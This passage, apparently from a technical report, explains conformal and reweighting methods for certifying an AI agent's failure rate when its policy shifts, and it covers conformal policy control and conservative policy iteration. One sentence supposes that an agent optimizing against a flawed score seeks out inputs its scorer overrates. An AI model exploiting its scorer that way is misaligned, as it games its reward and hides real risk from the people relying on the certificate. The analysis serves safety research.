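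With N useful records, the most cautious finite threshold is the highest score among them. For continuous scores, the miss rate at that threshold exceeds 5% with probability 0.95ᴺ. To certify 95% coverage with 95% confidence, this probability has to be 0.05 or less, which requires N to be at least 59. So β cannot exceed about n/59. (The number of useful records is itself random. For a 95% chance of having at least 59, the expected number must be about 72.)

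The table gives the largest usable β for α = δ = 0.05 under each criterion.

| Criterion | Limit on β | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sets all finite | n/19 | 53 | 526 | 5,263 |
| Exact calculation, worst-case shift | n/59 | 17 | 169 | 1,695 |
| Bernstein, sharper version | n/128 | 7.8 | 78 | 782 |
| Bernstein | n/274 | 3.7 | 37 | 365 |
| Hoeffding | 0.041√n | 1.3 | 4.1 | 13 |

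The number 59 is close to ln(1/δ)/α, which is 60. The Bernstein bound multiplies this by 2(1−α) + 8/3, or about 4.6. Most of the gap between n/59 and n/274 therefore comes from using a general-purpose inequality even though an exact calculation is available. Pournaderi's final procedure bounds the variance more carefully, and setting its margin equal to α gives n/128 in the worst case.

Hoeffding's limit grows with the square root of n, so a hundred times more data allows a shift only ten times larger. The other limits grow in proportion to n.

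For a tolerance of α = 0.001 at the same confidence, the worst case needs about 3,000 useful records instead of 59, so 100,000 records support a β of only about 33.

### Which ratios matter

Few real shifts look like the worst case. The margin depends mainly on the variance of the Uᵢ, which Pournaderi bounds by

α²K² + (1−2α)αA.

Here A is the average ratio over the fraction α of the new policy's cases where the ratio is largest. The second term arises because the misses make up a fraction α of the new policy's cases and, in the worst case, are exactly the cases with the largest ratios. Both K² and A equal β when every ratio is 0 or β, and are smaller otherwise.

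Setting the margin in the sharper bound equal to α shows that the certificate is informative once

n > ln(1/δ) × [2A/α + 2K² + (2/3)(β + 1)].

At α = 0.05, the coefficients of A, K² and β are 40, 2 and 2/3. The average over the riskiest 5% of cases therefore matters far more than the single largest ratio.

In the earlier example of a rare subgroup, β is 21 but K² is only 1.2. The subgroup makes up 1% of the new data, so it fills a fifth of the riskiest 5%. The other four fifths have ratios just below 1, which makes A 5.2. The formula then requires about 670 records, compared with about 2,700 for the same bound computed from β alone and about 5,700 for the simpler Bernstein bound.

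Pournaderi's simulations compare the weighted method with an older one, *rejection sampling*, which keeps each record with probability w/β and calibrates on the remaining records, about n/β of them. With 2,000 records and a subgroup whose ratio was 51, rejection sampling returned every possible outcome for more than half of the calibration sets. The weighted method, using a slightly sharper inequality than Bernstein's, gave finite ranges that were typically 37% wider than those without a safety margin. Rejection sampling's coverage also depends on which records it happens to keep. When Pournaderi reran it 300 times on one set of 5,000 records, with a subgroup ratio of 21, coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%.

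The advantage disappears when the whole policy shifts. For the best-of-k agent, the top 5% of actions all have ratios close to k, and A is about 0.98k even though K² is only about k/2. The formula requires about 980 records for k = 8 and 1,100 for k = 9. With 1,000 records, this agent can draw about 52 proposals before any marginal set becomes infinite, but only 8 before the high-probability certificate becomes vacuous.

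### What no threshold rule can avoid

A better method might need a smaller margin, so Pournaderi also proves a lower bound on the margin for any rule that picks one threshold for all inputs. The proof constructs two scenarios that are hard to distinguish using the calibration data.

Suppose that the second world raises the chance of a high score at each input by ε·w(x), with ε very small. The new policy's miss rate at a fixed threshold then rises by ε times the average of w under the new policy, which is εK². The evidence for this change in n old records is proportional to nε²K²/(α(1−α)), because K² is also the average of w² under the old policy. The change stays hard to detect as long as this quantity is no larger than about 1, which allows an ε of up to √(α(1−α)/(nK²)). The miss rate can therefore differ between the two worlds by about

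√(K²α(1−α)/n)

without the data showing it. A rule that is safe in both worlds must be too cautious in one of them. Pournaderi's theorem puts the excess caution at 0.18 times this quantity or more, with probability at least ½ − δ, for δ up to 0.25.

The bound shows that the effect of a shift scales with K², but it doesn't locate the point where certificates fail. For α = 0.05, it applies only when K² is below n/5, and even then the excess it forces is at most 0.017. The n/59 calculation is more useful for finding that point.

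The lower bound has a variance of α(1−α)K², while the certificate must also allow for A. In the subgroup example the variance is 0.057 for the bound and 0.24 for the certificate, so the certificate's margin is about twice as large, ignoring constants. The weighted threshold cannot avoid the larger variance, because its coverage varies by exactly that much when the highest scores fall where the ratios are largest. It is an open question whether another method can avoid it.

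In the simulations with rare subgroups, the highest scores coincided with the highest ratios less than the pessimistic variance assumes, and a margin a quarter to half the size of the certified one would have been enough. But an agent that optimizes against a flawed score may seek out inputs that its scoring model overrates. Its largest prediction errors would then tend to occur where its ratios are highest, so the pessimistic variance seems the right one to use for it.

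### When K² is infinite

Pournaderi proved in November 2026 that errors in the weighted distribution of scores, which sets the threshold, shrink with the square root of the sample size if and only if K² is finite. This is the same rate as in ordinary statistics, and it doesn't depend on β, which can even be infinite. When K² is finite and the scores are continuous, the miss rate is approximately normally distributed around its target. Its variance is K²α(1−α)/n if the ratios are unrelated to the scores, but if they are related, two shifts with the same K² can differ in reliability. In the unrelated case, the margin under the normal approximation equals α when K² is about n/51, close to the exact worst-case limit of n/59.

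When K² is infinite, the rate depends on how heavy the tail of the weights is. If the probability of a weight above t falls like t⁻ᵖ, with p between 1 and 2, and the score no longer depends on the size of the weight among the very largest weights, then errors shrink like n^−(1−1/p), up to slowly varying factors. For p = 1.5, the theory predicts an exponent of −0.33, and Pournaderi measured −0.36 in a simulation as n rose from 250 to 16,000.

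The optimizer with a KL penalty λ and exponentially distributed rewards is an example of this. Its weights are proportional to e^(r/λ), so the probability that a weight exceeds t is proportional to t^−λ, which makes λ the tail exponent.

| Penalty λ | Errors shrink like | Records needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^−0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | n^−0.33 | 8 times as many |
| 1.1 | n^−0.09 | about 2,000 times as many |

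In this regime, a single record with an enormous weight can determine the threshold. A low score pulls the threshold down and causes too many misses under the new policy, while a high score pushes it up and makes the ranges needlessly wide. In Pournaderi's simulation, the records with the heaviest weights almost always had low scores, so the large errors were mostly dangerous ones, with too many misses.

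A margin based on the observed variance of the weights is invalid here because it is calculated from a normal distribution, which the errors do not follow. The calculation still produces a number because any finite sample has a finite variance.

### Clipping the ratios

A common remedy for extreme weights is to *clip* them, replacing each weight w with min(w, c) for some limit c. This makes the estimate steadier, but the weighted records then represent a slightly different policy from the one the agent will use. The resulting bias in the miss rate is at most the average amount by which the weights exceed c under the old policy. Pournaderi keeps the guarantee valid by subtracting the bias from the tolerance α and calibrating to the remainder. The certificate is vacuous if the bias is α or more.

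Conformal policy control caps the policy's own ratio instead of clipping the weights. This cap changes what the agent does, so the weights still match its behavior and no bias arises.

Clipping works well for the rare subgroup. With c = 1, the bias is 0.01, which lowers the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.04, but the largest ratio falls from 21 to about 1. By the formula above, the certificate then needs about 160 records instead of 670.

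Clipping is much less useful for an agent whose typical behavior has changed. Clipping the best-of-16 agent's weights at 8 gives a bias of about 0.10, twice the tolerance. Similarly, Pournaderi found that for a smooth shift with a largest ratio of about 4, the best clipping level was that largest ratio, which means no clipping.

Clipping is still the only option when the weights have no upper limit, because the certificate requires a finite β. For the optimizer with exponential rewards at λ = 1.5, the best clipping level is around 130, which uses about two thirds of a tolerance of 0.05. The certificate then requires about 50,000 records, although exp(KL) is only 2.5.

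### Estimating the ratios

An agent has to estimate the ratio if the contexts have also changed, or if it uses the visiting ratios from the Markov approach. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use its odds, p/(1−p), as the weight, where p is the predicted probability that an input is new. Any constant factor cancels when the weights are turned into shares. In the wing-noise data, coverage averaged 91.0% with weights from either logistic regression or random forests, against 90.8% with the true weights. But the random forest sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the odds at 99.

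An estimated ratio adds a bias of its own. Pournaderi shows that the miss rate can exceed the certified level by at most the largest difference between the true and estimated distributions of the scores. This can be much smaller than the error in the ratio, because mistakes that are unrelated to the scores do no harm. An experiment with a true maximum ratio of 4.07, 2,000 calibration records and a tolerance of 0.1 compared two estimators, each fitted to 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs:

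| Estimator | Average error in w | Resulting bias | Estimated largest ratio | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.002 | 6.5 | 0.057 |
| Kernel method | 0.69 | 0.003 | 36 | 0.196 |

The kernel method's bias was negligible, but its estimate of the largest ratio was about nine times too high. This overestimate pushed the margin past the tolerance and made the certificate vacuous, even though the shift was mild.

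An analyst cannot detect the bias from the calibration data, because the same records and estimated weights are consistent with both the true new distribution and the one that the estimate implies. An analyst with lower and upper limits for each ratio can keep the exact guarantee by using the lower limits for records at or below the threshold and the upper limits for those above it, but the resulting ranges are wider.

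Estimating the ratio can also slightly reduce the variance of the miss rate. Pournaderi analyzes a case where the model for the ratio has the right form and the analyst fits it to the calibration inputs and four times as many new inputs. The predicted variance, multiplied by n, was 0.718, compared with 0.736 for the true ratio, because the fitted weights partly correct for chance imbalances in the calibration inputs. Fitting the ratio to separate data, with as many old and new inputs as calibration records, raised this figure to 0.787.

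Even when w is known exactly, β, K² and A depend on its whole distribution, and the largest ratio in a sample is not a proven upper limit. An agent that caps its own ratio knows β by design. It can estimate K² and A from inputs alone, without observing any losses, but this takes many inputs when some cases are rare. In the subgroup example, half of a sample of 10,000 old inputs contains only 2.5 members of the subgroup on average. With K² and A estimated from so few cases, and 5,000 calibration records, Pournaderi's ranges were 29% wider than those without a margin, compared with 10% wider when the exact values were available.

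## Guarantees when the agent chooses its next policy from the same data

The limits on β in the last section assume that someone chose the policy before looking at the calibration data. An agent that wants to improve will more often estimate the risk of many candidate policies from the same records, then deploy the boldest one that seems to be within the tolerance. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen policy's estimated risk is likely to be too low. Prinster and colleagues credit the name for this effect, the *optimizer's curse*, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

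Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyze a case that translates directly to policies. An agent has m candidates that all have the same risk p, which is above α, and a fallback that never fails. It tests the candidates in order on n records and deploys the first one for which (failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. If q is the probability that a single bad candidate passes, and the candidates' results are independent, the risk of the deployed policy is

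p × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

When p = 0.15, α = 0.10 and n = 100, a candidate passes if it has nine failures or fewer, so q is 0.055.

| Candidates m | Chance of deploying a bad one | Risk of the deployed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 43% | 0.065 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.102 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.141 |

Twenty candidates are enough to break the guarantee. With 1,000 records, q falls to about one in 800,000, and it takes over 800,000 candidates to break the guarantee. The number of records an agent needs therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

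Reweighting makes the curse worse because it adds noise. In the three-action world, estimating the new policy's risk of 0.234 from 1,000 old records gives a standard error of 0.045. If twenty candidates each had that risk and standard error, and their errors were independent, the lowest estimate would average about 0.15. With 1,000 fresh records for each candidate, it would average about 0.21. Candidates that have moved further from the old policy have noisier estimates, so a search for the lowest estimate tends to favor them. Real candidates often resemble each other and share the same records, so their errors are correlated and the effective number of candidates is smaller.

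### Paying for the search

The simplest fix is to choose a policy with one half of the data and certify it with the other. The second half played no part in the choice, so the earlier bounds apply. But the usable β is proportional to n, so halving the records also halves β. For 1,000 records and α = δ = 0.05, the worst-case limit on β falls from 17 to 8. The agent also gets only one attempt, because if the policy fails and the agent tries another on the second half, it is again using the same data to choose a policy and certify it.

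Another repair is to allow for errors in all the candidates at once. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that if losses lie between 0 and 1 and the fallback's risk is at most α, the deployed policy's expected risk is at most α + D, where

D = √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 candidates, D is 0.056 with 1,000 records and 0.018 with 10,000. Doubling the number of candidates raises D only to 0.061 with 1,000 records. An agent with a safe enough fallback can keep its risk within α by aiming for α − D. In some constructed cases, the risk under this selection rule exceeds α by an amount of order √(ln m/n), so a better proof could not remove the excess, though a different selection rule might.

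D is much larger for reweighted losses because they range up to β instead of 1, which multiplies D by β. With 100 candidates and 1,000 records, D reaches a tolerance of 0.10 when β is 1.8. With 100,000 records, this happens when β is about 18. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is just as pessimistic.

### One round of feedback

The data can also influence the new policy through training. Fannjiang and colleagues define *feedback covariate shift*, in which an agent uses records drawn independently from one distribution to form a new distribution, then draws its next input from the new one. The probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. The rule that turns the data into a new distribution can be arbitrary, provided it ignores the order of the records. The definition covers protein design, active learning (where a model picks the examples it will learn from)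 and cars that steer using learned vision.

A small example shows why ordinary weights fail here. An agent tossed a coin to choose between variants A and B, tried A, and succeeded. Its learning rule repeats a successful choice 90% of the time and switches after a failure 90% of the time. This time, by chance, it proposes B. Relative to the coin toss, its current policy has likelihood ratios of 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so ordinary weighting assigns 90% of the weight to the old record and 10% to the new action.

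Now suppose B would also succeed. If the agent had tried B first, it would have proposed A next only 10% of the time. The two orders are equally likely, so the record and the new action should each get 50%. Ordinary weighting gives the new action a fifth of the weight it should have.

Fannjiang and colleagues correct this by computing each record's ratio under the policy the agent would have learned if the new action had replaced that record in the data. Because the new action's outcome is unknown, they repeat the calculation for every possible outcome and keep those that look plausible alongside the weighted records. The resulting set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. A direct implementation with 100 records and 100 possible outcomes would train about 10,000 models. Training on separate data avoids the problem because the calibration records then don't influence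 the policy, but it leaves fewer records for calibration.

### Many rounds of feedback

An agent that keeps learning chooses each action in light of all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the argument to this case. Suppose that an analyst sees all n + 1 observations but not their order. The probability that observation i came last is

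(sum of f over the orderings that end with i) / (sum of f over all orderings),

where f is the joint probability density of the observations in a given order. These probabilities serve as the weights, and the prediction sets then have the stated coverage for any joint density. If all orderings are equally likely, every weight is 1/(n+1), and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. The usual assumptions about the data are therefore needed only to make the sums manageable.

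In general, there are too many orderings to compute over. Twenty records and one new action have about 5 × 10¹⁹. The order of records from a single fixed policy doesn't matter, which reduces the number of cases. But if an agent starts with 100 such records and then takes five actions, retraining after each, about 12 billion cases remain. The analyst must also know f. Prinster and colleagues derive more tractable versions of the calculation for shifts that an agent causes itself.

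### Why a valid description is not enough for a choice

Both methods attach valid prediction sets to the actions of a given policy or learning rule. If the agent computes these sets for many policies and deploys the one whose sets look best, the deployed policy depends on the calibration data in a way that the weights do not correct for, and the guarantee no longer holds. Prinster and colleagues describe this as the difference between a descriptive and a prescriptive use of conformal methods.

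Fannjiang and colleagues allow almost any learning rule, but treating the choice of policy as part of that rule creates a circular dependency. The weights depend on the policy, the policy depends on the calibration result, and that result depends on the weights. According to Prinster and colleagues, a 2023 attempt to build conformal sets into an optimizer ran into this problem and had to search for a policy consistent with its own calibration.

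Many safety problems also have no setting that can be adjusted to reduce the risk. A prediction set that misses too often can be enlarged, but when the risk is that a protein will be hard for a cell to produce, the agent can reduce it only by proposing different proteins.

### Correcting after each failure

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, avoids weights altogether. The agent keeps a working error rate αₜ, which sets how cautious it is, and changes it after each action:

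αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + h(α − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, and h is a small step size. A failure makes the agent more cautious and a success makes it slightly bolder. Over T actions the intermediate terms cancel, so

average failure rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₌ᴛ₊₁)/(hT),

where the last α is the working rate after the final action. If the agent never fails when αₜ is zero or below, the working rate can't fall below −h, and the excess over α shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This holds for any sequence of events, even an adversarial one.

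The guarantee covers only the long-run average failure rate. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the failure rate over 1,000 actions is at most 0.111, but the agent can fail twelve times in a row before the rule forces it to be completely cautious. That may be acceptable for forecasting electricity demand, but an agent whose first serious failure would end the deployment needs a bound that applies before it acts.

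### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues presented conformal policy control at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as a way to make the choice of policy part of the calibration. The agent has a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π₁, and it considers only the policies between them that result from capping the likelihood ratio:

π^(β)(a|x) = min(π₁(a|x), β π₀(a|x)) / ψ(β).

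The divisor ψ(β) is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the safe policy when β is as small as the smallest ratio between the two policies, and the optimized policy when β is as large as the largest ratio. Because of the division by ψ(β), the largest ratio between the capped policy and the safe one is β/ψ(β), which can be larger than β.

To choose β, the agent starts at the safe end and works upwards. At each value it computes new weights wᵢ for the calibration records and checks whether

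(Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α.

The extra term stands for the next action, which the agent has not yet drawn. The method assigns it worst-case values, the maximum loss of 1 and the largest weight any action could have. The agent stops at the first β that fails the test and deploys the policy for the last β that passed.

The table applies this to the three-action world, assuming that each action and failure appears in the record exactly as often as expected.

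| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Largest ratio | True risk | Test value, n = 100 | Test value, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 | 1.7 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.0998 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 3.3 | 0.123 | 0.152 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 10 | 0.234 | 0.304 | 0.242 |

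With a tolerance of 0.10, the agent stops at β = 0.5 if it has 100 records and at β = 1 if it has 1,000.

The direction of the search matters because the estimates are least reliable for the policies furthest from the safe policy. If the agent started with those and stopped at the first policy to pass, it could easily pick one that passed by chance. When it starts near the safe policy and moves outward, it has to pass every test along the way, including the more reliable early ones.

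This can make it miss good policies. Suppose the safe policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the optimized policy takes them with probabilities 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82, and only B causes harm. Both policies have a risk of 0.09. But at β = 1 the capped policy takes B 47% of the time, so an agent with a risk tolerance of 0.10 stays close to the safe policy and never reaches the optimized one.

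### The largest admissible weight

The test puts a ceiling on the largest weight. Write r for the weighted average loss on the calibration records. The weights sum to about n, so the condition rearranges to

w_max ≤ n(α − r)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the largest admissible weight is about 56 for n = 1,000 records and about 5.6 for n = 100. It also depends on how much of the tolerance is left. At n = 1,000, it falls to 11 when r = 0.09 and rises to 111 when r = 0, the weight at which marginal prediction sets start to become infinite. With fewer than nine records, even a safe policy with no recorded failures fails the test at α = 0.1.

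Staying within the ceiling of 56 is necessary for passing the test, but it doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. For example, the best-of-k agent with k = 55 has a largest ratio of 55 and a K² of about 28, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of only about 36. If failures are unrelated to the weights, an estimated risk of 0.05 then has a standard error of about 0.036, and the true risk could plausibly be 0.10. This noise appears in a separate term in the theory.

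### Sampling from the capped policy

A model that writes long sequences has too many possible actions to compute ψ(β) by summing over them. The agent can instead use rejection sampling to draw exact samples from the capped policy. It can draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), or draw one from the safe policy and accept it with probability min(1, π₁/(βπ₀)). With either method, it repeats until it accepts an action.

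On average, the agent accepts a fraction ψ(β) of draws from the optimized policy and ψ(β)/β of draws from the safe one, so sampling from the safe policy is more efficient when β is below 1. In the three-action world at β = 2, the rates are 60% and 30%. Rates can be much lower for long sequences. In the earlier example of 100 choices between a cautious and a bold option, the two policies overlap so little that the agent accepts only about one episode in 26 at β = 1. Prinster and colleagues also describe drawing from a mixture of the two policies, and a Markov chain method for cases where rejection sampling is too slow.

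### The theorem and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1,

expected risk ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) ε.

The term ε measures how much the choice of β depends on individual records. If β is calibrated on all but one of the n calibration records and the new observation, its value may depend on which one is left out. The relative change between two such values is their difference divided by the smaller, and ε is an upper limit on the average relative change. For α = 0.1, the bound is 0.109 at ε = 0.01 and 0.19 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, which corresponds to β doubling on average, the bound is 1, which is vacuous.

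The proof compares the agent with an imaginary one that knows all n + 1 observations but not which came last.

1. For a fixed β, each observation is the last one with probability equal to its normalized weight, so the weighted average loss is exactly the risk. The imaginary agent picks the largest β for which this average and all those at smaller β are within α.
2. The real agent doesn't know the last observation and assumes the worst about it. Its β is therefore never larger than the imaginary agent's.
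3. If the real agent chose the same β whichever observation came last, its risk would be at most α. In fact its choice can vary, and ε measures by how much.
4. Multiplying β by some factor changes the probability of any action by at most that factor. A small relative change in β therefore has only a small effect on the risk.

The last step holds for any pair of policies because capping the ratio makes the policy change smoothly. The agent doesn't have to assume that the losses are smooth, which would be an assumption about the world. The number of β values on the grid doesn't appear in the bound, unlike the number of candidates in D.

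The stability term is not just an artifact of the proof. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample for a related method, in which a setting changes the loss on each record instead of the policy. Here it is for α = 0.1 and losses of at most 0.15:

| | Setting 1 (boldest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Record 2 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
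| Record 3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Two records are used for calibration and the third is the new case. The agent searches from the safe end, adding a worst-case loss of 0.15 for the new case. If record 1 is the new case, the agent chooses setting 1 based on records 2 and 3, and record 1 has its highest loss at that setting. The same happens with record 2 at setting 2 and record 3 at setting 3. The expected loss is 0.15, even though every choice passed its test.

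For conformal policy control, ε depends on the weights, and the theorem gives no formula for it. With 1,000 records and a largest weight at the ceiling of 56, one record can account for 5% of the total weight. Changing that record's loss from 0 to 1 moves the test value by 0.053, more than half the tolerance, which could change the chosen β substantially. If the largest weight is 5, the same change moves the test value by only 0.005. The average that defines ε also counts the heaviest records most, because the new policy is most likely to produce them. A policy near the ceiling may therefore pass the test while the theorem guarantees very little about it.

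One remedy is to set the target below α. For the method that adjusts the loss, Prinster and colleagues recompute the chosen setting twice, once with an extra record that has no loss and once with an extra record that has the maximum loss. They use the larger change as an upper bound on the instability, then lower the target until the target plus the effect of that instability is at most α. This restores the guarantee at α if the agent knows how quickly the loss can change with the setting. They state that a similar result would hold for conformal policy control.

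### Stability for losses that can rise and fall

Angelopoulos (2026) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. *Conformal risk control* tunes a setting, such as the confidence threshold for a medical model to make a claim, to keep the expected loss within α. The original version requires that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The fraction of a model's claims that are false does not meet this requirement, because a stricter threshold can remove true claims faster than false ones.

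Angelopoulos compares the rule an agent applies to n records with a reference rule applied to all n + 1. If leaving out one record raises the average loss by at most s, and the reference rule's risk is at most α − s, then the agent's rule has a risk of at most α. If the loss never rises as the agent becomes more cautious, s is zero and the original guarantee follows.

For other losses, s depends on how clearly the data identify one setting. Suppose the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least 0.5 and stays well away from α at all bolder settings, and the loss on any single record changes at a rate of at most 1. With 1,000 records, the excess risk is then about 0.002. If the average loss comes close to α at two distant settings, removing one record can switch the choice from one to the other. Without any such conditions, Angelopoulos bounds the excess for a grid of settings by a term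 of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. For 101 settings and 1,000 records, this bound is 0.075, compared with the 0.056 that Aldirawi and colleagues obtain for 100 settings.

Prinster and colleagues consider neither set of results to contain the other. Angelopoulos's rule picks the least cautious setting that passes, while Prinster's also requires every safer setting to pass, so it is at least as cautious. Prinster's proof also uses a form of stability based on replacing a record instead of removing it, which is generally easier to satisfy. The main difference is that Angelopoulos's setting changes the loss on each record, while the setting in conformal policy control changes how often each action occurs.

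### Limits of conformal policy control

The theorem assumes exact weights, which over several rounds require summing over orderings. The working algorithm approximates them by treating all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies and dividing the capped policy's probability by the mixture's. This ignores the dependence of later policies on earlier records, which the exact weights were meant to handle. The algorithm also estimates w_max as the largest ratio in a sample of proposals, which may miss a larger one. In a single round, the agent could instead use β/ψ(β) as a true upper limit and would only need to estimate ψ. Over many rounds, the evidence for the algorithm has to come from experiments.

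The guarantee is also marginal, so it is less informative about a particular action in a particular context, as Prinster and colleagues acknowledge. They compare their approach with *Seldonian algorithms*, which return a solution only when there is enough evidence that it meets the user's constraints with high probability. Seldonian algorithms protect better against an unlucky calibration set but, unlike capping, cannot make someone else's unsafe policy usable. The two could be combined by capping a policy and then testing it on fresh data.

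Some of the other requirements are easier to defend. The user must know a safe policy, but Prinster and colleagues reply that a user who knows little can set α loosely enough that any reasonable baseline counts as safe. They suggest sequential tests to detect drifting contexts. The agent must also be able to compute how likely each policy is to take an action. Where it can't, they suggest estimating the ratio of these probabilities, although they acknowledge elsewhere that estimation errors void the guarantee.

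The capped policy can never take an action that the safe policy never takes, because β times a probability of zero is zero for every β. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one. This ensures that the optimized policy can take every action the safe one takes, but the optimized policy may still take actions that the safe one never does. Using the latest capped policy as the reference for the next round doesn't help, because it never takes those actions either. Rare actions can become more common, but only up to a limit. With a largest ratio of 56, an action that the safe policy takes once in a million times can become no more common than about once in 18,000.

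To try an entirely new action, someone has to add it to the safe policy and accept the risk without data. If the policy takes the new action with probability 0.01, the risk rises by at most 0.01, and the next 1,000 records will contain about ten trials of it.

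## Step-size rules that follow from the theorems

The argument that bounds the risk of adding one new action works for any change of policy. An agent that knows its safe policy's risk can therefore limit a new policy's risk by limiting how far the new policy moves from the safe one, without collecting new data or learning which actions are harmful.

### Two rules that need no new data

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two policies is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, or ½ Σ|π₁ − π₀| averaged over contexts. In the worst case, all of it moves from harmless actions to certain failures. Since no loss exceeds 1,

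R(π₁) ≤ R(π₀) + TV.

The reweighting identity gives another rule. The new risk is the average of wℓ under the old policy, and no weight exceeds β, so

R(π₁) ≤ β R(π₀).

Suppose the safe policy fails 1% of the time and the tolerance is 5%. The total variation rule then allows a TV of 0.04. Developers more often measure KL divergence. By *Pinsker's inequality*, TV ≤ √(KL/2), the TV stays within 0.04 if the KL divergence is at most 2 × 0.04², or about 0.003 nats. The ratio rule allows β = 5. The best-of-5 agent is exactly at that limit, and its KL divergence is ln 5 − 4/5, or about 0.81 nats, which is about 250 times the KL limit from the total variation rule. Its TV is 0.53, so the total variation rule only bounds its risk below 0.55, while the ratio rule bounds it at 0.05.

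Part of this gap is slack in Pinsker's inequality, which is loose when failures are rare. The smallest KL divergence at which the risk can climb from 0.01 to 0.05 is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041 nats,

so any policy closer than that is within the tolerance. This allows 13 times as much as Pinsker's inequality does, but still 20 times less than best-of-5 uses.

The rest of the gap reflects a real difference between KL and ratio limits. A policy can reach a 5% failure rate at only 0.041 nats by making each failure five times as likely and everything else slightly less likely. Best-of-5 also makes some actions nearly five times as likely, but it spreads the change over its whole range of behavior. Without a cap on the ratio, a policy at 0.81 nats could fail about 31% of the time. A KL limit controls the total amount of change, while a ratio limit controls how much more common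 any one kind of failure can become, which makes the ratio limit much more useful when failures are rare to begin with.

Total variation is the better measure for actions that the safe policy hardly ever takes. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, the ratio of 10,000 makes the ratio rule useless, but the TV is only 0.01. An agent can combine the rules. For any β of 1 or more,

R(π₁) ≤ β R(π₀) + E(β),

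where E(β) adds up the probability by which the new policy exceeds β times the old one. At β = 1 this is the total variation rule, and when E(β) is zero it is the ratio rule. An agent that takes the best of four proposals 99% of the time and tries something entirely new 1% of the time has a risk of at most 0.04 + 0.01, which just meets the tolerance.

Both rules assume that the safe policy's risk is known. If 1,000 records contain no failures, the risk is below 0.003 with 95% confidence, and the ratio rule allows β of about 17. This matches the limit from the exact worst-case calculation for weighted certificates. If the 1,000 records contain ten failures, the upper confidence limit on the risk is 0.017, which reduces the usable β to 3 from the 5 that the observed failure rate of 0.01 would allow. Pournaderi describes an earlier method by Park and colleagues that applies the ratio rule to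 prediction sets, and notes that the sets usually miss far less often than the user allows. The rule is this cautious because it treats every failure as if it had the largest ratio.

The per-action limits shrink quickly as tasks get longer. If an episode has 100 actions and the loss depends on the whole episode, β = 5 allows a ratio of only 1.016 per action, and a TV of 0.04 allows 0.0004 per action.

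### Conservative policy iteration

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to ensure that each update improved an agent. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an update with a guaranteed gain. They discount a reward received t steps ahead by a factor of γᵗ, so roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps matter. The method concerns rewards, but it also applies to safety if the reward is one minus the loss.

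The *advantage* of an action in a given state is how much better it is to take that action once, and then follow the current policy, than to follow the current policy throughout. Let π′ be a proposed policy whose actions have an average advantage of A in the states that the current policy π visits. It looks better than π, but it may lead the agent into states that π seldom reached, where nobody knows how well it works. Kakade and Langford therefore mix in only a little of it:

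π_new = (1 − m)π + mπ′.

Write ε for the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state. With performance scaled to the same range as a single reward, the guarantee is

gain ≥ m/(1−γ) × [A − 2mγε/(1 − γ(1−m))].

Until π′ chooses its first action, the agent is in states that π would have visited, so the measured advantage applies. The agent can reach unfamiliar states only after that. The penalty therefore grows with m² when m is small, while the gain grows with m, so a small enough step always helps. If γ is above one half, a full switch to π′ never has a guaranteed gain, because A cannot exceed ε.

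If rewards lie between 0 and R, the step size m = (1−γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the agent follows the new policy π′ on one action in 4,000, and its performance rises by at least 0.00125. In runs of 100 actions, the mixed policy takes at least one action from π′ about 2.5% of the time, so this step size is of the same order as the one the total variation rule allows.

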